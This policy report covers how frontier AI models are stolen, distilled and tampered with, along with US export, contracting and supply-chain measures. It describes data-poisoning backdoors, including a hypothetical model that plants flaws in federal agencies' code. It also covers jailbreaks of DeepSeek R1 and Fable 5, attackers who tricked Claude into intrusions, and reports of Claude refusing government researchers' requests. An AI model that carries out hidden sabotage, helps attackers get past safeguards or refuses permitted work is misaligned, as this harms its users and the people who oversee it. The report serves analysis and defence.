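| Stolen weights | A working copy of the model | No confirmed theft by December 2025 | Computer-crime and trade-secret law |
| Stolen trade secrets | Methods, designs and code | A conviction in January 2026 | Trade-secret and economic-espionage law |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | Large campaigns, reported mostly by the companies affected | Terms of use, possible sanctions |
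| Tampering | Influence over what the model does | Experiments and one researcher's public demonstration | Computer-crime law, if the attacker broke in |

### No confirmed theft of weights

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. But weights have leaked without a break-in. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

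The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of good security. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. Even if the developer does notice, California's law doesn't require it to report the theft until someone is hurt. A foreign intelligence service that steals weights also has no reason to disclose the theft.

State-sponsored hackers target technology companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The targets were so varied that the campaign is not evidence of an attempt to steal model weights, but a group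 that can attack 30 organisations at once could easily include every leading AI developer among its targets.

### The engineer who copied Google's secrets

The best-documented loss involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and copied more than a thousand over about a year. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run AI models in its data centres. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. While still working at Google, he founded an AI start-up in China. On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

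The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made both trade secret theft and economic espionage federal crimes. Stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, and prosecutors must also prove that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. Information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer with careless security could therefore lose the law's protection.

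This law probably deters Northlake's engineers more than it deters foreign spies. Police could arrest Ding because he lived in California, but a hacker abroad can stay out of the United States. Prosecution is also slow. The verdict came more than two years after Google discovered the uploads in late 2023. Nor can a conviction erase a competitor's knowledge of a stolen training method.

Other countries have similar laws. Under the UK's National Security Act 2023, anyone who obtains a trade secret for a foreign power faces up to 14 years in prison. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets lets companies sue but leaves criminal penalties to each member state. In 2021, China made it a specific crime to steal trade secrets for foreign organisations or supply trade secrets to them.

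### Tampering with a model

An attacker may prefer to change a model rather than copy it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model work badly, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests can catch sabotage, but subversion is harder to find because the model can have a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

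In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. If one person could do this, a government agency could presumably do more. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number of documents needed barely rose with model size, so a huge training set may not dilute their effect. Frontier models are far larger than those tested, however, and the result may not carry over to them.

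Suppose attackers fill public repositories with poisoned code before Northlake trains Heron. Heron might then write sound code for most customers but leave a hidden flaw whenever it recognises a federal agency's program. The Bureau of Permits could install that code even though no one had broken into Northlake. Encrypting the weights would not help, because the poison arrives in data that Northlake chose to collect, and neither would trade-secret law, because nothing has left the company.

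Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies to test developers' computer systems and private specialists, with the developers' agreement, to try to poison frontier models. They also propose voluntary federal guidance and new government research programmes on detecting tampered models. The test attacks look most valuable, since Northlake can't know whether its checks would catch a poisoned model until someone tries to get one past them. Banerjee and Aarne also warn of a model that schemes for an attacker without a trigger, though they thought models were not yet capable of this.

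### What Executive Order 14409 leaves out

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, lists protecting intellectual property as an aim but assigns no agency to defend developers against theft. The security tools in section 2(c) are for government bodies and critical infrastructure. The vulnerability clearinghouse might fix a flaw in a program that Northlake uses, but the fix would be for everyone who runs the program. The criminal provision does not provide this defense either, because it would not have given priority to a case like that of Ding, who needed only a notes app to take trade secrets.

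Other presidential documents do more than Order 14409 to address theft. In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that made foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority. It also told agencies to give developers timely information about cyberattacks and foreign spies. Trump replaced it in June 2026, in the same week as Order 14409, with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, the new memorandum directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries. These agencies do most of their work in secret, so outsiders will struggle to tell how much help developers get.

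Threat intelligence can be practical. An agency might warn Northlake that a foreign service has set up a fake recruitment firm to approach the company's engineers, or list the network addresses a hacking group is using. But if the warning is classified, only staff with a security clearance can read it. A company with many foreign engineers may have few people who qualify for a clearance, and they may not be allowed to tell colleagues why they should change a setting.

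### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company could distill Heron's skills without a break-in by opening thousands of accounts, asking difficult questions, discarding the poor answers and training its own model on the rest. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer sees the appeal in reusing the result of one expensive query. The resulting model is smaller and costs less to run, but it has only selected skills from the original, and training it still takes computing power.

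Distillation is also legal and common. Northlake might distil its own model, Heron, to offer customers a cheaper version. The dispute is about competitors that distil a model in breach of the developer's terms of use, often through false accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Defense One (2026). Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, few enough that it could pass for a busy customer's. The same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek.

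More accusations followed in September. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disrupted attempts it attributed to several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning (the working a model produces before it answers) and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture.

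The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, so independent evidence matters. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that distilling American models had become a mainstream industrial practice that Beijing encourages. This confirms that the practice is widespread but doesn't show how much it contributed to any particular model. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further and concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models". The report has a classified annex, so the committee may have better evidence than it published.

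American trade-secret law offers weak protection against distillation because it expressly allows reverse engineering, and Northlake sells Heron's answers to anyone who pays. Northlake would have a better case against a rival that used false identities to obtain Heron's hidden reasoning, because the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. Northlake could also sue for breach of its terms of use, but a judgment from a California court would have little effect on a company with no assets in the United States.

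### Washington's response to distillation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", known as NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to tell American AI companies about foreign campaigns and their methods, help the companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold the attackers accountable. The memorandum named no company. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

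A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would turn these aims into a procedure:

1. Within 180 days, the executive branch identifies foreign organisations that have extracted capabilities from US frontier models, and those that supply the fraudulent accounts.
2. It publishes a list of the attackers, reports to Congress 30 days after the assessment and updates the report every year for three years.
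3. A committee of officials votes on whether to add them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.
4. The president may also freeze any property they hold within US jurisdiction.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, a week after its introduction. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

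Just Security defends the word "may" in the last step because a president who can choose whether to impose sanctions has something to bargain with. This works as long as the other side believes the threat. In July, US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique, said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft, and promised nothing specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the same month that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". By October the government had listed nobody over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

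Adding a company to the Entity List might not achieve much. The US government added Zhipu in January 2025 because it believes the company helps China's military, and Zhipu still builds some of China's leading models. Sanctions would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers more closely, and firms that have built products on Chinese models with public weights would have to work out whether they could keep using them.

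Controls on computing power may have more effect. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has restricted certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already provide this service must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such limits would greatly affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Blocking distillation would have a nearer-term effect, on the later training that companies use to improve existing models.

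The cheapest way for the government to help American companies would be to advise them on what antitrust law lets them share. If Anthropic discovers a network of false accounts, it could pass the details to OpenAI and Google within minutes. Just Security, citing Bloomberg, reports that the companies share little such information because they are unsure what antitrust law permits. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing cybersecurity information. A similar statement on sharing information about distillation would cost almost nothing and would not require Congress to act.

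Companies can also change their products to make distillation more expensive. According to Zhou, Anthropic has introduced a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. Such measures can't end distillation, because customers can still train other models on the answers they buy.

### Export controls on weights

Export law governs what American companies send abroad and, for some technology, what they reveal to foreigners inside the country. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department applied export controls to model weights for the first time. The rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used for his reporting requirement. As Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the rule gave 18 close allies preferential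 treatment and almost completely barred countries under an arms embargo. Other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import.

Under the rule, data-centre operators that wanted advance approval to receive controlled technology would also have had to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra. Mondaq notes that the rule warned cloud companies they could be aiding an export violation if they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights.

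None of this came into force in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. Companies do not have to follow the rule, although Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement rather than a rescission.

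A licence requirement would have restrained developers such as Northlake, which might have needed permission to store Heron in some foreign countries, but it would have done little to stop an intruder from copying Heron. The security conditions would have done more to prevent theft, because they would have made foreign data centres harder to break into. The administration dropped them with the rest of the rule and has not replaced them.

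### The restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law in a new way, to cut off foreigners' access to two running models.

- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive security work. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department requires a licence before Anthropic provides either model to any foreign person. Anthropic disables both for everyone.
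- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sues the government.
- **26 June:** A second letter exempts certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.
- **30 June:** The department lifts the restriction on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns worldwide. Mythos 5 remains limited to selected American organisations.

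The first letter covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the restriction also shut out Americans.

The trigger was a report by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

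The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as put by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws. After two weeks of tests, the company reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including one of its smallest, could write the same code.

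Those tests are Anthropic's own, but they bear on whether the restriction made sense. If foreigners could still use other models that did the same thing, taking Fable 5 away from them prevented very little. The government also reportedly had no plans for a similar restriction on rival models with comparable abilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, Commerce's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

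The restriction was poorly suited to preventing theft. It did not make Anthropic's servers harder to break into, and it did not address the jailbreak, which would have worked just as well for an American criminal. Cutting off foreign users could in principle have reduced distillation, but companies that had already opened thousands of false accounts would have lied about their nationality.

### Whether using a model is an export

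The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. The department can send these letters without publishing a proposed rule or asking for comments, and had often used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

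The second ground explains a restriction on Chinese nationals better than one on Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter covered foreign nationals from every country without specifying which military-intelligence uses the models would support.

A more basic problem is that someone who asks a model a question may not have received an export at all. Handing the weights to a foreigner would almost certainly count as an export, so the letter's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers. An ordinary customer sees only the model's answer. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code.

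The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, because enough answers can reveal what the model has learned. *Harvard Law Review* objects that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that particular answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for banning every use of the model.

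Congress seems to have assumed that the department lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. As of late November, the bill had passed only the House, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The department had a plausible case for controlling the weights, but its claim over customers' access had little legal support.

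Mayer Brown points to a more orderly option, in which the department could list the abilities that concern it in a temporary category that export law reserves for emerging technologies. Every developer would then know the threshold in advance, and officials would find it harder to single out a company they disliked. It was reasonable to suspect them of doing so in June, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to blacklist Anthropic.

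### Allies who depend on American models

Companies and governments in allied countries lost access to both models without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski say their contracts gave them no remedy. Businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight. The think tank CEPA argues that a measure meant to stop attackers hurt defenders.

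That harm was probably small this time, because the outage lasted 18 days and older models remained available. A longer restriction would be more serious, because attackers might get similar abilities elsewhere while defenders waited for a licence. Mythos 5's return on 1 July did not help most allied defenders, since Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international partners.

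Few allies could replace American models with their own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with neighbours and keep up basic security. Most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary failings, such as unpatched software.

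They also suggest keeping models with public weights in reserve. The best of these now come from China. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated attack at which Mythos Preview had succeeded. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. It is therefore a weaker but usable substitute. Nobody can switch off a copy that a country already holds, though China could stop its companies from publishing the next version.

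If the United States restricts models again, its allies may reasonably build their own, as Europe did with satellite navigation, or turn to Chinese models in the meantime. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe spent heavily on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading in any case, and Kimi K3's results support their argument.

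### How much help developers should accept

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted on AI security ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems as the top priority. The agenda also calls for sharing classified intelligence with developers, vetting people who handle sensitive systems, and spending public money on security that no company could justify commercially, such as tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights. Northlake might never recover the cost of developing that hardware, but every developer could use it.

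Deterrence is the least certain of these. The government has to identify who carried out a theft and punish them visibly enough for others to notice. Its slow response to distillation, even though companies named the suspects, is not encouraging.

The other forms of help also have drawbacks. Vetting could drive away foreign researchers, on whom American developers rely heavily. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford University report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Classified help is hard for outsiders to judge. If the NSA guarded Northlake's weights and an intruder still got in, the public might never learn whether the company or the agency was at fault.

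Dependence on the government may be the greater danger. When the Commerce Department lifted its restriction, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, advance copies of its threat reports and a "significant" amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, and they may well improve security. But Anthropic made them while negotiating over whether it could sell its main products. A developer that also relied on federal staff to protect its data centres would find it even harder to refuse the government's requests.

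The government should start with help that gives officials little control over developers. Agencies could warn developers about particular threats, clear a few more of their security staff to read classified warnings, and, with their permission, try to break into their systems. A written contract could bar the government from using what it learns from these tests to restrict a model's release, except under a published procedure. Allies need a similar promise, including notice before their access is cut off and continued access for the people who defend their hospitals, banks and power grids.

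## Security conditions in government contracts

The Pentagon can set security rules for AI developers without an industry-wide law because it is one of their customers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced deals with four frontier developers in 2025, each worth as much as $200 million. In May 2026 it made agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks. Companies that want this business have to accept the Pentagon's terms, which can include how they guard their model weights.

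### How a purchasing rule works

A purchasing rule needs a clause that states the duty, evidence that the supplier is meeting it, and a consequence for failing to meet it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has a new clause on large language models that illustrates this. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause took effect on 19 October and covers purchases of language models, or of products in which one is an important feature, when government data will go into or come out of the model.

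The supplier must tell the agency about incidents and about changes to the model. It must also pass some of its duties on to subcontractors that handle the data, and check that they can protect that data. It can use the subcontractors' written statements, audit reports or FedRAMP certificates as evidence. The supplier remains responsible even when another company controls the model, so a small firm that sells an agency a chatbot built on another company's model would need that company to promise to report incidents promptly.

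A supplier that lies about its security can lose the payment or the contract. Under the False Claims Act, the government can also recover three times its loss, plus penalties, if the supplier knowingly made a false claim for payment. A supplier's signed statement about its security is therefore useful evidence even without an inspection.

However, the GSA clause covers the government's data. Northlake could keep every federal document private and still store Heron's weights on a poorly secured server.

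### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress has told the Pentagon to write contract terms that cover the AI models themselves. The NDAA for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, has two main provisions on AI security. The table is based on the texts in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that the Pentagon uses | AI that the Pentagon acquires, with its weights, code, data and methods |
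| Threats named | Tampering, data leaks, malicious instructions in a model's input, copying a model through its answers, jailbreaks, malicious code in model files, supply-chain attacks | Insiders, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, accidental exposure |
| What the Pentagon must produce | A department-wide policy and a review of current practice | A security framework, then contract terms based on it |
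| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026, but no date for the framework or the terms |

Section 1513 matters more to developers. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. It also covers the data and methods used to build a model, so Northlake probably could not comply by securing only the copy it delivers.

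The framework must match the level of protection to the harm that theft or tampering would do, and give priority to the most capable systems. For these, the strictest requirements must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". This goal is more demanding than anything in the California or New York laws and is clearly meant to protect against foreign intelligence services. But the word "similar" gives the Pentagon wide discretion, and the statute also requires it to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

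To bind suppliers, the Pentagon must put the requirements into the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, its book of standard contract terms, or take similar action. It must also build as far as possible on existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive information.

The contract terms could also draw on two other provisions. Section 1533 sets up a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Section 6601 directs the head of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization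 Act* (2026). Developers would not have to follow that guidance unless the Pentagon wrote it into their contracts.

### Why the terms may take years

The Pentagon appears not to have published the section 1513 framework or a draft contract rule. The law doesn't require it to publish the June update or the August report, so it may have told Congress more than it has made public.

Even a finished framework would take time to reach contracts. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* warns that the rules needed to carry out a defence act can take two to four years or longer. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act, but the Pentagon did not finalise CMMC until autumn 2025.

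On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to start on 10 November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026). That phase would have made outside assessments a condition of many more contracts. For now, contractors must still assess themselves, as SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) notes. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the Pentagon suspended the phase partly because businesses have had difficulty meeting the existing standards.

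Section 1513 would therefore add stricter requirements to a programme whose existing requirements many companies don't meet. The Pentagon doesn't have to wait for all of them to comply before applying the new requirements to frontier developers, which have far more money for security than a workshop that makes aircraft parts. The statute already gives priority to the most capable AI systems.

### What S. 5601 would add

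Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to issue reporting rules for its largest AI suppliers. The Vanguard USA (2026) sets out two tests that a company would have to meet:

- it has, or is seeking, Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total;
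- it spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, counting affiliates, or it uses a model from a company that did.

A covered company would have to describe how it vets staff, guards against insiders, controls access, secures its supply chain and prevents theft of its model weights. It would also have to report known or suspected security incidents, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took significant actions unprompted. The company would submit this information with its bid and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

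The company would have to report urgent problems without waiting for its next certificate. It would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model.

Banks told Vincent that adversaries are working to "exploit any weak link" as the Pentagon signs up more AI companies. Gillibrand was concerned that the Pentagon was moving towards using very powerful AI without sensible safeguards. The notification system came from her earlier bill, S. 4656, which would have required contractors to rapidly report stolen weights or poisoned training data, according to Defense One (2026). The bill's text on GovInfo also covers break-ins at a model's cloud, hardware and data suppliers if they could reasonably affect the version the Pentagon receives.

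Like Biden's reporting duty, S. 5601 would not set a security standard, and the insider-threat guidance the Pentagon would have to write would be voluntary. Section 1513 calls for a high standard but sets no date for it. The two would work well together, because officials could use the reports under S. 5601 to decide which protections to demand first.

### Northlake as a Pentagon supplier

Suppose S. 5601 and its rules were in force at the start of 2027. Northlake has a $70 million contract with the Pentagon and bids for another worth $50 million. It has spent $1.5 billion on AI research over three years, so it meets both tests.

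| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Northlake bids and files its security report. |
| 2 May | Its first 90-day certificate is due. Northlake confirms that nothing has changed. |
| 3 May | Engineers discover that an outsider has copied Heron's weights. |
| 6 May | The 72 hours end. Northlake must have told the Pentagon. |
| 13 May | If Northlake reported on 6 May, the Secretary must have told the Armed Services committees by now. |
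| 31 July | The next certificate is due, and it must reflect the theft. |

The Pentagon would learn of the theft within three days, while California and New York might never learn of it if nobody was harmed. The Pentagon could then check whether Northlake's engineers had left Pentagon systems exposed and ask the intelligence agencies to look for the thief, but a hospital would benefit only if officials passed the warning on.

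The seven-day deadline starts only when the company discovers that a problem is "material". If Northlake's lawyers took a month to decide that a flaw was material, the Pentagon could wait five weeks for the report. The rules could limit this delay by setting a deadline for that decision.

The second test would also apply to a firm with $100 million in Pentagon contracts that builds its product on Heron and does no AI research. Such a firm can't see how Northlake vets its engineers. If Northlake already files reports, the firm should be able to rely on them. Otherwise the firm would have to certify facts it can't check, and Northlake would have to give every large customer sensitive details about its defences.

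### The 2027 defence bill

S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and will expire in January if Congress doesn't pass it. Its best chance this year would be as part of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, since Congress usually passes an NDAA in some form. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes language Banks worked on for the NDAA that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats. Banks cited concerns about Chinese nationals in American AI laboratories.

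A House proposal on the same subject is much weaker. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the Pentagon write guidance for AI contractors on vetting, access controls, monitoring and espionage, but it explicitly would not require contractors to follow that guidance. The proposal has no minimum contract size, so the guidance would address small suppliers that S. 5601 leaves out.

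The difference fits a wider pattern. In July, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that the House version was generally friendlier to industry, while the Senate at times took a more rigid approach. On insider threats, the Senate's approach looks better. Voluntary guidance would help a company that wants to improve, but the Pentagon would still not know which suppliers had ignored it. Reports on access controls would also be more useful than a focus on nationality, because a log that flags unusual copying works regardless of who does it.

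The House version's other main security provision for AI is section 1706, on information sharing. The House has passed its bill, but a dispute over military policy stalled the Senate's. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that the final bill was still unsettled, with a bipartisan push to add limits on exports of AI chips to China. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported the addition. The limits might slow Chinese developers, but they would not require an American supplier to protect its model weights.

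### Chinese models on government computers

Purchasing rules can also exclude a product because of where it comes from. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary can grant exceptions for research, testing and some national security work. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

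House bill H.R. 10670 would impose a federal ban on Chinese models with public weights. It would affect civilian agencies most, because the Pentagon already has a ban. The bill had not become law by early December.

The main argument for a ban is the risk of tampering. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own isolated computers need not send any data to China, but the model might still contain a backdoor. A ban would deprive agencies of cheap models they can adapt and keep, which may not be justified for lower-risk uses such as sorting public comments on an isolated machine. Officials also need to study these models, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3, so any ban should have an exception like the Pentagon's.

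A ban on Chinese models would be hard to enforce. An American company could train a Chinese model further and sell it under a new name. The agency buying it might never know unless the contract required the supplier to disclose the original model.

### The case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's harshest power as a buyer is to declare a supplier a supply-chain risk. It can then refuse the supplier's products and bar other contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Congress wrote the laws that grant this power to keep out products that someone might sabotage or use to spy. In 2026 the Pentagon used two of these laws against an American company over a disagreement about contract terms.

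Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that later talks broke down over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Commerce Department used a different power when it restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June.

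Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) compares the laws.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
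| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against this designation | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts |

The government argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse to cooperate. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused during a live operation.

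Anthropic replied that it had no hostile intent, that the Pentagon had less drastic options, and that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the government cited. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

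The majority held that the 2018 supply-chain act does not require malicious intent and that judges should defer to the government on national security. It acknowledged that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the act requires before an exclusion, but called this a harmless error. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the act did require malicious intent.

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The majority in Washington, working from the same basic facts, said it followed from the company's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with Anthropic's public views on AI safety.

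The Pentagon is right that soldiers need to know whether their software will work. That is a good reason to buy a different model or keep Claude out of live operations, but a much weaker one to stop a contractor from using Claude to check code for a payroll system. Because the designation can cover that use too, it looks more like a way to pressure a supplier than a response to a particular danger.

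### What the ruling means for other suppliers

The broad reading of the act could affect any developer that restricts how customers use its models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) warns that the government can now use the act against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. If the Pentagon asked Northlake to remove Heron's block on attacks against bank networks, Northlake might lose much more than one contract by refusing.

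Mondaq says contractors that use Claude have no duty to remove it or sign a certificate until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review advises them to treat the order as an active requirement anyway. This is sensible because Claude may be hidden inside another company's product, and finding it takes time. The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all activities involving Anthropic.

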